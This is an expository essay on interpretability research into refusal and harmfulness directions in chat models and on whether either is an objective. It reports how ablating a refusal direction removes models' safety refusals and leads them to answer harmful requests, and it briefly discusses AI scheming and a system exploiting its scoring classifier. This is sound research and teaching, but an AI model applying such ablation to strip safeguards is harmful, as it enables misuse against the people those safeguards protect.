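# Refusal and harmfulness directions in chat models: is either one an objective?

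## How a chat model's refusals can be studied from the inside

A chat model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is a large language model trained to hold a conversation. Chat models answer most requests but refuse some, chiefly those that ask for help with something harmful, and their refusals tend to open in the same few ways ("I'm sorry", "I cannot"). Anyone can study refusals from the outside by sending a model many requests and counting how many it refuses. A researcher with a copy of the model can also study them from the inside, by recording and altering the intermediate results of the calculation that produces each reply. Researchers in this field, called mechanistic interpretability, have found internal states that accompany refusal, but they disagree about whether those states are a switch, a judgement about the request, or something closer to a goal.

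### How a model learns to answer and to refuse

Developers first train a language model to predict what comes next in an enormous collection of documents. After this stage, the model continues a text in whatever way is likely, and it does not consistently answer questions or refuse to.

Those habits come from a second round of training, which *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes as typically having three phases. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example replies. Preference optimisation uses pairs of replies to the same prompt, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected, and shifts the model towards the chosen one. In the last phase, reinforcement learning, a fixed rule checks the model's answers (to mathematics problems, for instance) and rewards the correct ones. Examples of refusing are mixed in with examples of other behaviour. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports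 that the recipe for Olmo 3, an openly documented chat model, uses 2.1 million examples for imitation and 150,000 preference pairs, and that one of the safety datasets supplies 10,957 of the examples and 2,203 of the pairs. The developers' report, *Olmo 3* (2025), gives safety scores after each stage, including how often the model declines the requests in HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful prompts.

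*How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) shows how preference pairs teach refusal. The model under training writes several answers to a harmful prompt. If one is a refusal and another is unsafe, the two become a pair, with the refusal as the chosen reply. The training data also includes short harmless requests in the same form as the harmful ones ("Write...", "Explain..."), because the safety data would otherwise pair short task requests almost only with refusals. A model trained without them could learn to refuse because of a request's wording. This training rewards the right reply but doesn't determine how the model arrives at it, so two models that refuse the same prompts could have quite different reasons for doing so, or nothing that should be called a reason.

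### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A model handles text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. For each token it carries a list of numbers, the residual stream, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, describe as the shared channel through which the model's parts exchange information. At the start the list only encodes the token itself. It then passes through a stack of layers, each with two components. An attention module brings in information from other tokens, in a chat model always earlier ones, and a component known as a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms each token's list separately. Both read from the list and add their output to it:

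list after the layer = list before the layer + attention output + MLP output

At any layer, then, the list equals the starting code plus everything the layers have added so far. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) studies the internals of Qwen3-4B, a small open model that has 36 layers and carries 2,560 numbers per token. After the last layer, the model turns the list at the final token into a probability for every possible next token, picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again. The list at one token and one layer is called an activation.

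Every chat model has a chat template, a fixed set of tokens placed around the request that users do not normally see. The tokens before the request open the user's turn, and the tokens after it close that turn and open the assistant's. In Llama 2, the closing part is one short marker. In the Qwen models, it consists of an end-of-turn marker, line breaks, a start-of-turn marker and the word "assistant". *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024) calls the tokens after the request the post-instruction tokens. They are identical for every request, so any difference in their activations between a request for a cake recipe and a request for a bomb recipe must have come from the request, through attention.

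The two most important positions in this frame are the instruction token, which is the last token of the user's request, and the decision token, which is the last token before the reply begins. The probabilities that the model computes at the decision token determine whether the reply opens with "I cannot" or with "Sure". Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, compared activations at these two positions. The whole request is available to the model at both, so a difference in activations points to how the model processed the request between them.

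### Directions and how to find them

A list of 2,560 numbers is a point in a space of 2,560 dimensions, and a direction is a fixed line through that space. An activation's projection is a single number that measures how far the activation lies along the line. It is the sum of the products from multiplying each entry of the activation by the matching entry of a vector of length 1 that points along the line. Cosine similarity is the projection divided by the activation's length, so it depends only on where the two vectors point. A value of 1 means they point the same way, 0 means they are at right angles, and −1 means they point opposite ways.

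A direction in a model's activation space may not mean anything. The working assumption is the linear representation hypothesis, under which a concept corresponds to a direction and an activation's projection onto that direction measures how strongly the concept is present. Barez and colleagues treat this hypothesis as a useful approximation. It works well for many concepts, but models are known to encode some in curved or multidimensional shapes.

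The simplest way to find a direction is the difference in means. Researchers run the model on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, record the activations at one layer and one token position, average each set, and subtract the harmless average from the harmful one. Arditi and colleagues used 128 requests of each kind, drawn from separate collections. The subtraction picks up every systematic difference between the two sets, including unintended ones, and Itai and colleagues warn that leftover differences between such collections can leak into the direction. They instead built both kinds of request from one template. For example, "Write a tutorial on how to" can end with picking the lock on a front door or with drafting a weekly meal plan, and little else changes. Directions from these matched pairs changed Qwen3-4B's refusal rate more than directions from unmatched sets did.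 However, the test questions, though new, were built by the same procedure as the matched pairs, which may make the method look better than it is.

The other common tool is a probe, a simple linear predictor that a researcher trains on labelled activations. It multiplies each number in the list of activations by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. Its weights also form a direction, so probes and differences in means often serve the same purpose.

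### Steering and ablation, with numbers

Suppose the residual stream held only two numbers, and the average activation was (4, 1) on harmful requests and (1, 1) on harmless ones. The difference in means is r = (4, 1) − (1, 1) = (3, 0), so the averages differ only in the first number. The vector of length 1 in the same direction is r̂ = (1, 0).

Two new requests might produce the activations (3.5, 2) and (0.8, 2). The first has a projection of 3.5 and a cosine of about 0.87, while the second has a projection of 0.8 and a cosine of about 0.37. A probe that uses the projection, with a threshold of 2.5, halfway between the two averages, would classify the first request as harmful and the second as harmless.

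Steering adds the direction to an activation x while the model runs:

x' = x + r

For the harmless-looking request, this gives (0.8, 2) + (3, 0) = (3.8, 2). The first number is now close to that of the harmful average, and the second is unchanged. Researchers often multiply r by a positive factor to strengthen or weaken the push, or by a negative factor to reverse it.

Ablation removes an activation's component along the direction:

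x' = x − r̂r̂ᵀx

Here r̂ᵀx is the projection, and multiplying it by r̂ gives a vector along r̂. For the harmful-looking request, the projection is 3.5, so ablation gives (3.5, 2) − 3.5 × (1, 0) = (0, 2).

Steering moves every activation by the same amount, while ablation removes whatever amount of the component each activation has. Ablation turns both (3.5, 2) and (0.8, 2) into (0, 2), so the first number no longer distinguishes the two requests in later layers. An average harmless request has a first number of 1, so ablation does not make a harmful request look like an average harmless one. Arditi and colleagues steer at a single layer, at all token positions, but ablate at every layer and every position, which keeps later layers from writing the component back in.

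### Reading a property is not the same as finding its use

If the later layers of the two-number model computed the reply from the second number alone, the probe on the first number would sort requests just as well as before but would have nothing to do with refusal. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) asks whether a model uses the information that a probe finds, which early work had largely assumed. It may not, because information can remain in the residual stream from an earlier step, or the probe may have picked up something that is only correlated with the property.

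Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, measured this gap in one case. They told Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, to answer true-or-false questions deceptively, and used a probe that detects truth from the model's activations. They split the activations into thousands of simpler components with a tool called a sparse autoencoder. They then ranked the components by how closely each aligned with the probe, and separately by how sensitive the model's answer was to each. The two rankings shared only about 12 percent of their top entries. Removing components that ranked high on both lists flipped the answer on 13 to 27 percent of statements, depending on how many were removed. Removing an equal number that ranked high only for alignment with the probe flipped 6 percent, and removing random components flipped 1 percent.

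Probe accuracy and causal effect can differ in either direction. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports both cases in vision models that count objects. In the middle layers, swapping image tokens between images flipped predictions even where probes recovered little about the count. In the last layer, a probe could read the count from some image tokens, but swapping them no longer affected the prediction.

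Researchers use steering and ablation to test whether a direction affects a model's reply. Both methods change the amount along that direction and leave the rest of the activation alone. A changed reply is evidence of causal influence, but an unchanged one is harder to interpret because the model may also hold the same information somewhere the intervention did not touch, as Barez and colleagues point out.

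### Why researchers also push in random directions

An intervention can change the model's reply even if the chosen direction has no specific role in refusal. A large enough push in almost any direction will produce activations in the later layers unlike any that occurred in training, and the model may then start or stop refusing only because it no longer works properly. The standard safeguard is a random-direction control, which repeats the intervention at the same strength with a randomly drawn direction to test whether the effect still occurs.

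Random directions are convenient controls in high dimensions because they are unlikely to resemble the direction being studied. Two random directions in a plane can easily lie close together, but in 2,560 dimensions they are nearly always almost at right angles. The random directions that Itai and colleagues drew had a cosine of zero, give or take about 0.02, with the directions they were studying. Pushing Qwen3-4B along the random directions didn't clearly change how often it refused to answer, though they ran this control only once.

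The effect of a random direction depends heavily on how strongly it is applied. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), three random directions had no effect when the push was smaller than the activation itself, but at a much larger strength, one of them partly collapsed the model's refusals. A single random direction is therefore a weak control, and it is better to use enough of them to show how much their effects vary. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) used ten in a study of whether models recognise text that someone else has placed at the start of their reply. In four models, ablating the refusal direction narrowed the gap between planted and genuine text more than any of the ten random directions did. In a fifth, Qwen3-14B, a random direction narrowed it by about as much, so the size of the effect in that model can't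 be attributed to refusal in particular.

Random directions have a weakness as controls because they may not correspond to anything the model represents, so removing one may have less effect than removing a real feature. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026), which studies refusals of politically sensitive questions, therefore also removed directions for sentiment and formality. If removing those had also stopped the refusals, the effect would not have been specific to the political direction.

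An intervention that passes these controls has a specific effect, but it can still produce that effect in an unintended way, by disturbing several features at once. Barez and colleagues add that a direction which affects refusal need not be the only place where a model represents refusal.

### The question

Arditi and colleagues used these tools to find a refusal direction in each of the 13 open chat models they examined. Removing the direction stops a model from refusing, and adding it makes the model refuse. Zhao and colleagues later found a harmfulness direction, read at the instruction token, that separates harmful from harmless requests whether or not the model refuses. Either direction may represent something other than what its name suggests. Arditi and colleagues say that theirs could represent "harm" or "danger", or have no simple description.

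The refusal and harmfulness directions may be objectives that the model works towards, or only parts of the mechanism that produces its replies. The refusal direction makes a model turn down harmful requests, so it resembles an aim to avoid harm. The harmfulness direction marks requests as harmful, so it resembles the standard such an aim would use. But each could play its role without being an objective, just as a thermostat's switch controls the heating and its thermometer registers the cold, though neither is the temperature setting.

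## What an internal state must do to count as an objective

A chat model may have no part that corresponds to a thermostat's temperature setting. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, deny that goals are distinct states inside a network that cause its behaviour. If they are right, nothing inside a model can be an objective, including the refusal and harmfulness directions.

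### The case against inner goals

The essay challenges the worry that AI systems will scheme, that is, pretend to share their developers' aims while pursuing others. The researcher Joe Carlsmith observed in a report on scheming that some discussions of it picture an AI with a "goal slot" and a separate "goal-achieving engine". In this picture, if someone changes the goal in the slot, the engine pursues the new one just as smoothly. Belrose and Pope use "goal realism" for the view that goals come first and explain behaviour. They defend "goal reductionism", the view that a network only learns a collection of habits that different situations trigger. On this view, a goal is a compact description of those habits, which people may or may not choose to apply.

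One argument against a general-purpose slot is that it would be inefficient. The network would have to store information that is useless for its present goal but might serve another, and forgo shortcuts that work only for the present goal. Training a whole network for one task usually gives better results than building it from reusable modules, so on this argument training should produce networks without a slot. This is suggestive at best, because evolution also shapes whole organisms, and they still have separate hearts and livers.

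In a more interesting argument, Belrose and Pope grant that a network might contain something that looks like an objective. They imagine a hospital planning system in which a language model proposes several operation plans, a classifier estimates each plan's risk of leading to a malpractice lawsuit, and the system picks the plan with the lowest score. An engineer could reasonably label the classifier "the objective", but the system's behaviour also depends on which plans the language model tends to propose. If the system could choose from an enormous number of plans, it would pick odd ones with misleadingly low scores, such as having staff clean the operating room constantly and never operate. It would not pick a plan to blackmail the management into cancelling all surgery, because the classifier was trained on ordinary medical plans and nothing in that training would lead it to give the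 blackmail plan an extremely low score.

The essay also discusses a puzzle from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. A frog snaps at flies, but small black dots in its habitat are often flies, so a frog that aimed at black dots would have eaten just as well. The frog's evolution therefore doesn't determine which of the two it aims at. Fodor considered this a problem for the theory of natural selection, whereas Belrose and Pope conclude that the frog has no precise inner goal. Refusal training raises the same puzzle because it rewards a model for refusing the requests that developers labelled harmful. A state that responds to harm fits that training no better than one that responds to whatever people tend to label as harmful.

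### Replies to the case

In a comment on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Carlsmith gives the example of someone who buys a flight to New York because they want to go there. The buyer represents that goal and how the purchase serves it, and this representation helps explain the purchase. An account that treats goals only as summaries of behaviour risks leaving this representation out.

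David Mathers, another commenter, separated two claims that the frog argument conflates: that a pattern of firing neurons represents something and causes the frog to snap, and that there is an exact answer to what the pattern represents. The pattern can be physically real even if "fly" and "black dot" are equally good readings of it. Mathers also asked whether interpretability research provides evidence for inner representations, and whether it provides any for goals in particular.

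Describing a system as having a goal can also help us predict what it will do in new situations. Suppose a chess program has never promoted a pawn to a knight, which is rarely a good move. Its past moves give us no reason to expect a knight promotion, but if we assume the program is trying to win, we can predict one in the few positions where it is the best move. This supports describing the program as having a goal, but doesn't by itself show that some part of the program is the goal.

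Belrose and Pope hold that an agent's goals cannot change unless its behaviour would change in some possible situation, which they take as a sign that behaviour is more basic than goals. They admit in a footnote that the argument isn't conclusive, because someone could identify goals directly with brain states. In the comments, Belrose added that the essay was not meant to deny that some AIs will be well described as having goals. This leaves room for a middle position, in which an inner state causes the difference in behaviour and both sides are partly right.

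An objective in this modest sense is an internal state that determines what the system works to bring about, rather than merely accompanying a behaviour. It does not need to occupy a separate part of the system or have exact content. But a state can influence every choice a system makes without being what the system as a whole works towards, as the hospital classifier shows.

### Five tests

No single source defines what an internal state must do to count as an objective, so the five tests in the table come from several literatures. Steering experiments test for causal sufficiency, and ablation experiments test for causal necessity. Direction of fit comes from the philosophy of mind, and use in planning from the philosophy of intention. Stability across contexts is similar to a criterion used in work on whether language models have beliefs.

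| Test | What passing looks like in a network | What failing looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Causal sufficiency | Adding the state makes the model pursue the outcome, and adding random directions at the same strength does not | The model behaves as before, or random directions have as much effect |
| Causal necessity | Removing the state ends the pursuit and leaves the model's other abilities intact | The model pursues the outcome as before |
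| Direction of fit | The state persists when the outcome has not come about, and the model acts to bring it about | The state changes to match whatever the evidence shows |
| Stability across contexts | The same state has the same effect in other languages, roles and tasks | The state has its effect only in the setting where researchers found it |
| Use in planning | The model uses the state to choose between courses of action, including steps that pay off only later | The state sets off a fixed response |

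The two causal tests are the easiest to run, but they rule out the least. A thermostat's switch passes both, since closing it by hand turns the heating on and removing it keeps the heating off. The thermometer is also a cause, because ice on the sensor will start the heating. The setting is different because turning it from 18 degrees to 22 leaves the thermometer and switch working exactly as before but makes them produce a warmer room. In a chat model, changing the equivalent of the setting would not affect what the model detects about a request or its ability to refuse, but would change what it uses them for.

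For stability, the nearest published standard concerns beliefs. Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein proposed in 2024 that an internal representation counts as a belief only if it meets four conditions, which Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, set out as follows:

- Accuracy: the representation is generally true in cases where one would expect the system to get things right.
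- Coherence: it fits together logically with the system's other representations.
- Uniformity: it works in the same way across different subjects.
- Use: it helps to produce the system's output.

Uniformity and use apply to objectives almost unchanged, but accuracy does not, because an unfulfilled aim isn't an error. A harmfulness direction could therefore meet all four conditions without being an objective, and would instead be something like a belief that the request is harmful.

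The uniformity requirement has been hard to meet even for truth, the most studied case. Friedman and Duede describe a truth probe that other researchers trained on affirmative statements and that failed on negated ones. Later work found a more general pattern with two directions, one that tracks truth and another that also depends on whether the statement contains a negation. A refusal direction taken from one kind of request in one language could similarly fail on other kinds of requests or in other languages.

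Use in planning is the most demanding of the five. Researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso described on the AXRP podcast (2025) studying it in a small network that plays Sokoban, a maze-like puzzle game. The aim is to find how a network represents a long-term goal and turns it into action, first in a small model and later in large language models.

The philosopher Williams, whose work Friedman and Duede discuss, has asked whether language models have intentions. Williams's criteria for an intention include that it functions to make the world match its content, concerns outcomes some way off, and involves a commitment that resists reconsideration. One candidate is a kind of internal feature that directly raises or lowers the probability of particular words. When Claude writes a rhyming couplet, such features can represent the rhyme word well before Claude writes it. Williams concludes that these features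 plausibly function to make the world match their content and can concern text at least ten tokens ahead, but that the evidence for commitment and planning is weaker.

An internal state can fail the planning test and still be an objective, since people act on many of their aims out of habit. Someone who cares about honesty seldom works out whether a particular lie would benefit them. Passing the test isn't enough to make a state an objective either. The hospital system consults its classifier to choose between plans, but the classifier's score only estimates how likely a lawsuit is. The system acts on that estimate because a separate rule picks the plan with the lowest score. A system's objective may therefore lie in how its parts work together, rather than in any single part.

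### Direction of fit

The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe introduced the idea behind this test in 1957. A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the purchases don't match the shopper's list, the mistake is in what he bought. If they don't match the detective's list, the mistake is in that list. *Intention* (Thompson, 1998) explains that the shopper corrects a mismatch by changing what is in the basket, while the detective corrects it by changing his list. A desire is like the shopper's list and a belief is like the detective's.

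The two lists could contain the same words, so a reader could not tell which was which. Similarly, a probe can show that a direction in a model's activations correlates with harmful requests, but not whether the direction is a record or an instruction. That depends on what happens when the direction does not match the world.

In 1983 John Searle built the idea into a general theory of mental states. Beliefs and desires both have conditions of satisfaction, which are the ways the world must be for the belief to be true or the desire to be fulfilled. They differ in whether the mental state or the world is responsible for the match. An intention must also cause the action that satisfies it, so a man who intends to raise his arm has not carried out that intention if someone else hoists the arm with a rope and pulley. "Responsible" remains a metaphor. A false prediction about tomorrow and an unfulfilled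 wish for tomorrow both fail because the world did not turn out a certain way, and the theory has to explain why only the prediction was a mistake.

Lloyd Humberstone (1992) explains the difference between belief and desire in terms of further intentions. Roughly, someone who believes a thing intends not to believe it if it is false, and someone who desires a thing intends to make it so. This is a demanding standard for a chat model, which would need intentions about its own beliefs before it could have any beliefs.

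Michael Smith's 1994 account is easier to turn into an experiment because it describes beliefs and desires only by what they tend to do. If something appears to the subject to be false, a belief that it is true tends to disappear, while a desire for it to be true tends to persist and disposes the subject to make it true.

*Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire* (Sobel and Copp, 2001) argues that belief and desire cannot be defined by whether a state tends to disappear or persist when its content appears not to be the case. If the appearance is itself a belief, the definition of belief is circular. If it is a mere appearance, there are counterexamples. An experienced driver who sees what looks like a puddle on a hot road has no tendency to stop believing that the road is dry. Desires can also disappear when the definition requires them to persist, as when a fan stops rooting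 for a football team once it starts losing. The paper argues that leaving the kind of appearance open fails too, because a desire can then meet the definition of belief. For example, settled contentment with never having seen Paris tends to drive out the desire to see it.

*Changing direction on direction of fit* (2012) instead defends a normative approach, in which beliefs and desires differ in how they ought to respond to the world. Sobel and Copp had already argued that normative versions must specify the same troublesome appearance. It is also unclear how to measure an "ought" in a network.

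These objections count more against direction of fit as a definition than as a test. An experimenter can put plain evidence into a prompt, check separately that the model has registered it, and then see whether the candidate state changes to match the evidence. The puddle and the football fan still show that one half of Smith's account is not enough. A state that ignores the evidence may only be a stubborn belief, so to count as an objective it must also lead the model to act.

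Applying the test requires a guess about a state's content. Suppose the harmfulness direction has the content "this request is harmful". If it worked as a desire, the model would try to make requests harmful, which is absurd. At most, the direction could inform another state whose content is that no harm occurs. The refusal direction is a better candidate because its content might be "this reply is a refusal", which a model could work to make true. We can check this by looking at replies that have begun to comply. If the refusal direction sets an outcome, it should persist and turn the reply back towards refusal, rather than fade as it should if it only records how the reply is going.

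This is harder to judge in language models because they learned by predicting text, and in a conversation they produce part of the text they predict. A strong expectation that the assistant will refuse makes refusal likely, so the same calculation can be described as the model wanting the assistant to refuse or being confident that it will. As a simpler case, suppose a robot built to shake hands starts with an expectation of how the handshake will go, and one parameter controls how much it revises that expectation when it meets a real hand. At a low value, the robot forces its own grip on the other person, and at a high value, its hand passively follows theirs. At values in between, the expectation is partly a forecast and partly an instruction.

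Some states may always have both directions of fit. In 1995 Ruth Millikan named them pushmi-pullyu representations, after the two-headed animal in Doctor Dolittle. When a hen calls her chicks to food, she both tells them that food is here and directs them to come. A honeybee uses its dance both to show other bees where the nectar is and to send them to it. A chick does not need to combine a belief about food with a desire to eat, because the call plays both roles. Millikan regarded such signals as more primitive than separate beliefs and desires, which can guide action only if an animal can combine them.

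A direction that registers a harmful request and triggers "I cannot" without any further step would be a pushmi-pullyu representation. It would be both a judgement that the request is harmful and a command to refuse, so either label alone would be incomplete. We can test for this by looking for cases where one occurs without the other, such as a model that registers the harm but answers anyway. This is why it matters that Zhao and colleagues report separate directions for harmfulness and refusal.

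How a state came about also bears on what it means. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, teleological theories hold that a representation's content depends at least partly on functions, usually understood as what natural selection or a similar process selected a thing for. In an AI system, training can take the place of natural selection, and a descriptive state then represents whatever training optimised it to reflect accurately. A chat model is first trained to predict text, which rewards an accurate grasp of what is harmful because people write differently about harmful things. Later preference training rewards only the reply. A harmfulness direction that formed during text prediction would therefore have a better claim to be purely descriptive than one that formed during preference training.

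### What theories of desire require

Philosophers disagree about whether a desire requires a particular kind of inner state. Dispositionalists hold that wanting something means being disposed to do whatever one believes will bring it about. On this view, a model that reliably acted to prevent harm would want to prevent harm, whatever its internals looked like. Removing its refusal direction might end that disposition, but this would not show that the direction was the desire, just as cutting a car's brake line does not show that the line was the driver's wish to stop.

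Interpretationists such as Daniel Dennett hold that a system has the desires attributed to it by the most useful interpretation of its behaviour. On this view too, internal states matter only through the behaviour they produce. If two interpretations predict that behaviour equally well, both can be acceptable, and there may be no further fact about which desire the system has.

Only representationalists require an inner state with the right role. Friedman and Duede describe such a state as one that carries information, can cause things to happen, has content that can be true or false (or fulfilled or unfulfilled), and plays a certain role in how the system works. For a desire, that role is roughly the one dispositionalists describe. A system that desires an outcome tends to act in ways that would produce it if the system's beliefs were true. Representationalists also require this disposition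 to belong to an identifiable state, and researchers can use steering and ablation to investigate whether it does.

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, who argue that language models do have desires, use a longer list of eight features and require a system to have enough of them. Besides the tendency to act, the list includes taking pleasure when one seems to get what one wants, believing it to be good, attending to reasons for having it, and having one's attention captured by information that bears on it. Most of these features don't concern refusal. An evaluative representation is a narrower notion. It represents how good or bad something is to the system in its present context, and a state must meet three conditions to count as one.

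The five tests therefore matter mainly on the representationalist view. If both directions failed all five, a dispositionalist could still say the model wants to avoid harm, and would look for evidence in what it does across many situations.

### Does a goal depend on who is describing the system?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goals objectively. Under one common definition, a system is directed at a goal to the extent that the hypothesis "it is optimising for this goal" predicts its actions well. Their running example is a mouse that may or may not want cheese as it moves through a maze. If the maze contains no cheese, every path is equally good, and random wandering looks the same as a determined search. If the prize is a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it turns, whether the mouse counts as goal-directed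 depends on how the researcher models the situation.

It is also hard to decide how specifically to describe an objective. A mouse that heads for the cheese may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just an end to its hunger, and a researcher can always add another qualification to the description. Looking inside the mouse may not help, since different systems can pursue the same goal by different mechanisms. A mouse could also search for cheese while being aware only of searching for something yellow.

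To support the point about mechanisms, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and then trained probes to identify each network's task from its weights. The probes did no better than chance. This is weak evidence about refusal directions, because researchers find those in the activations of a single model and can test them by changing them, whereas the probes had to find a way of encoding the task that was shared across the weights of many separately trained networks.

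Their use of animal research is harder to answer. They cite a study of mice in which the brain activity behind goal-directed behaviour tracked progress through a task, and the mice did not need to represent a particular goal to reach it. If chat models work similarly, a search for a state that represents the outcome could find nothing even though the model's behaviour is goal-directed. A failed test would then show that the direction is not an objective, but the model could still have one.

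Rajcic and Søgaard accept that measures of goal-directedness can be useful in practice as long as researchers are open about their assumptions. The modeller's choices mostly affect how the goal is described. One modeller may describe a model as avoiding harm, another as avoiding danger or blame, and the evidence may never show which is right. Removing a particular direction has the same effect on the model's replies under any of these descriptions. Choosing the tests does involve a judgement about what should count as an objective, so a reader with a different standard could accept the same measurements and reach a different verdict.

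### Is internal evidence too fragile without behaviour?

Friedman and Duede object to how researchers look for beliefs, desires or intentions inside a model. Researchers usually start with a candidate state and a list of features, and attribute the mental state if the candidate has them, but several mental states can share most of the list. A person can accept a claim for practical purposes without believing it, as a lawyer might accept that a client is innocent. Like beliefs, accepted claims influence action and have to be reasonably consistent with one another. But acceptance changes with the practical stakes, while beliefs respond to evidence and stay the same across contexts. A probe trained on true and false sentences cannot separate the two, so researchers have to vary the stakes and observe what the system does. A model could likewise treat a request as harmful out of caution without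 having any internal state that amounts to believing it is harmful.

When Claude writes a couplet and prepares to end a line with one rhyme word, a second possible word continues to influence how it writes the line. Williams treats this as evidence against Claude being committed to the first word, since an intention is supposed to settle what one will do. Friedman and Duede reply that people who plan well also keep a backup plan and let it shape how they carry out their main one. The internal evidence fits both readings, and only looking at the system's behaviour more widely could favour one.

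Friedman and Duede support their alternative with a case from neuroscience. Weakly electric fish sense objects through an electric field and adjust their signals to avoid jamming one another. Researchers had mapped this response by applying signals across the whole fish. When they observed the fish catching prey, they realised that such broad signals mostly come from other fish, while prey produces narrow ones. They then tested narrow signals and found a filtering mechanism they had missed in the earlier experiments. Friedman and Duede want studies of language models to begin the same way, by observing behaviour across many conversations. They suggest varying the training and system instructions, the kind of prompt, the tools available to the model, and how much of the earlier conversation it can still use.

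They do not ask researchers to stop looking inside models. Their objection applies less to steering and ablation than to probes, because steering and ablation experiments measure a change in behaviour. It still applies when that behaviour is a single reply to a single kind of request. Enough varied conversations might distinguish a model that refuses because it registers harm from one that reacts to certain words. But conversations alone would not show which internal state was responsible in either model, so they could not settle whether that state was an objective.

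## Experiments that erase or add a refusal direction

The claim that a single direction controls refusal comes from Arditi and colleagues, who studied 13 models from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3), ranging from 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. The developers of Qwen and Yi had trained safe behaviour by fine-tuning on examples, while the developers of the other three had used preference optimisation. A result that holds in all 13 models is therefore unlikely to depend on one company's training method.

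### Choosing one vector per model

Arditi and colleagues started from the difference in means between harmful and harmless requests. Chat models refuse nearly all harmful requests and answer nearly all harmless ones, so this difference mixes harmfulness with refusal.

They computed this difference at every layer and at every template token after the request. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers and five such tokens, which gives 160 candidate vectors. To choose among the candidates, they tried each one on 32 new harmful and 32 new harmless requests. Generating full replies every time would have been slow, so they looked only at the probabilities for the first token of the reply. Each family opens its refusals with one or two characteristic tokens, such as the "I" of "I cannot". If P is the total probability of those tokens, then

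refusal metric = log(P / (1 − P))

A value of 0 means a 50 percent probability that the reply opens like a refusal, −4.4 means about 1 percent, and 1.6 means about 83 percent.

Each candidate received three scores:

- Bypass score: the average refusal metric on the harmful requests when the researchers ablated the direction. Lower is better.
- Induce score: the average refusal metric on the harmless requests when they added the vector. It had to be above 0.
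- Side-effect score: how much ablation changed the model's next-token probabilities on the harmless requests. It had to be below 0.1 on a standard measure, the Kullback-Leibler divergence.

They chose the candidate with the lowest bypass score among those that met both conditions. They also excluded the last fifth of the layers, because a direction found there might just represent the word "I". Removing such a direction would stop refusals only by preventing the model from writing that word.

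The best vectors came from layers between about a quarter and three quarters of the way through each model. The best vector came from the decision token in nine of the 13 models, and from the end-of-turn marker directly after the request in both Llama 3 models. Strength also varied. Llama 3 8B's vector had an induce score of 7.7, which makes a refusal almost certain, while Llama 3 70B's scored only 0.13, which makes a refusal barely more likely than not.

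### Erasing and adding the direction on new requests

The main test used 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public collection covering ten categories, including fraud, disinformation and physical harm. Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of them. When Arditi and colleagues ablated the direction, refusals fell sharply and the models produced unsafe answers. The opposite test used 100 harmless requests, which the models normally answer. When the researchers added the vector at the layer it came from, the models refused these too.

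In one example, Gemma 7B was asked for three benefits of yoga for physical health. The unaltered model listed benefits such as improved flexibility and reduced back pain. With the refusal vector added, it declined on the grounds that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". This reply is consistent with two explanations. The vector may have made the model wrongly treat yoga as harmful and refuse for that reason, or it may have triggered the refusal directly, and the model then wrote the sort of reason that usually comes after "I am unable to".

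Arditi and colleagues scored replies in two ways because neither was reliable alone. One score checked for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry", and the other came from Llama Guard 2, a model that Meta trained to recognise harmful content. The two scores sometimes conflicted. After the refusal direction was erased, Llama 3 70B answered a request for irrefutable evidence that the Earth is flat by explaining that it is round, which is neither a refusal nor harmful. In another case, Qwen 72B wrote that it could not help with something illegal and then helped.

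Removing the direction did little damage to other abilities. Llama 3 70B's score fell from 79.9 to 79.8 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and from 91.2 to 90.8 on a set of school mathematics problems. Qwen 7B and Yi 34B lost more. Every model did worse on TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions. Its questions touch on conspiracies and stereotypes, which are close to topics that models tend to refuse.

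### What "necessary and sufficient" means here

Arditi and colleagues conclude that the direction is both necessary and sufficient for refusal. Their experiments support the claim that refusals of plainly worded harmful requests ordinarily depend on the direction, but not the stricter claim that no refusal can occur without it. When the Llama 2 models were given their standard instructions, which developers place before the conversation and which include explicit safety rules, they still gave no harmful answer to most requests after ablation. The same instructions made little difference to two Qwen models. All 13 models reply without reasoning first, and ablation has had weaker effects in models that do reason.

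Adding the vector is also "sufficient" for refusal only in a limited sense. It causes a refusal because the rest of the network turns the vector into one, just as closing a thermostat's switch heats a room only if the boiler works.

The researchers chose each vector because removing it stopped refusals and adding it caused them. Its success on new requests shows that these effects generalise, which is informative because it was possible that no candidate would have them. But since the researchers selected for these effects, that success is not independent evidence that a difference in averages identifies what inside the model normally determines whether it refuses.

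The limit on side effects also made the search more likely to find a narrow mechanism, something like a switch, whether or not the model contained a broader aim. A state that shaped harmless replies as well, as a general concern for the user's welfare might, would probably have exceeded that limit.

The two main tests measured only whether a model declined a request in conversation, so they can't distinguish a switch that turns refusal on from a goal of avoiding harm. If the direction were such a goal, removing it should also change how the model behaves when there is nothing to refuse. For instance, the model might stop warning a user about a dangerous mistake, or stop preferring the safer of two plans. In preliminary checks by Arditi and colleagues, removing the direction did not seem to change the model's personality or its behaviour outside refusal. This fits a switch better than a general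 goal, although the checks were not designed to look for such a goal.

They describe their work as an existence proof. It shows that a direction with these effects exists, but not whether there are others.

### Why many vectors can have the same effect

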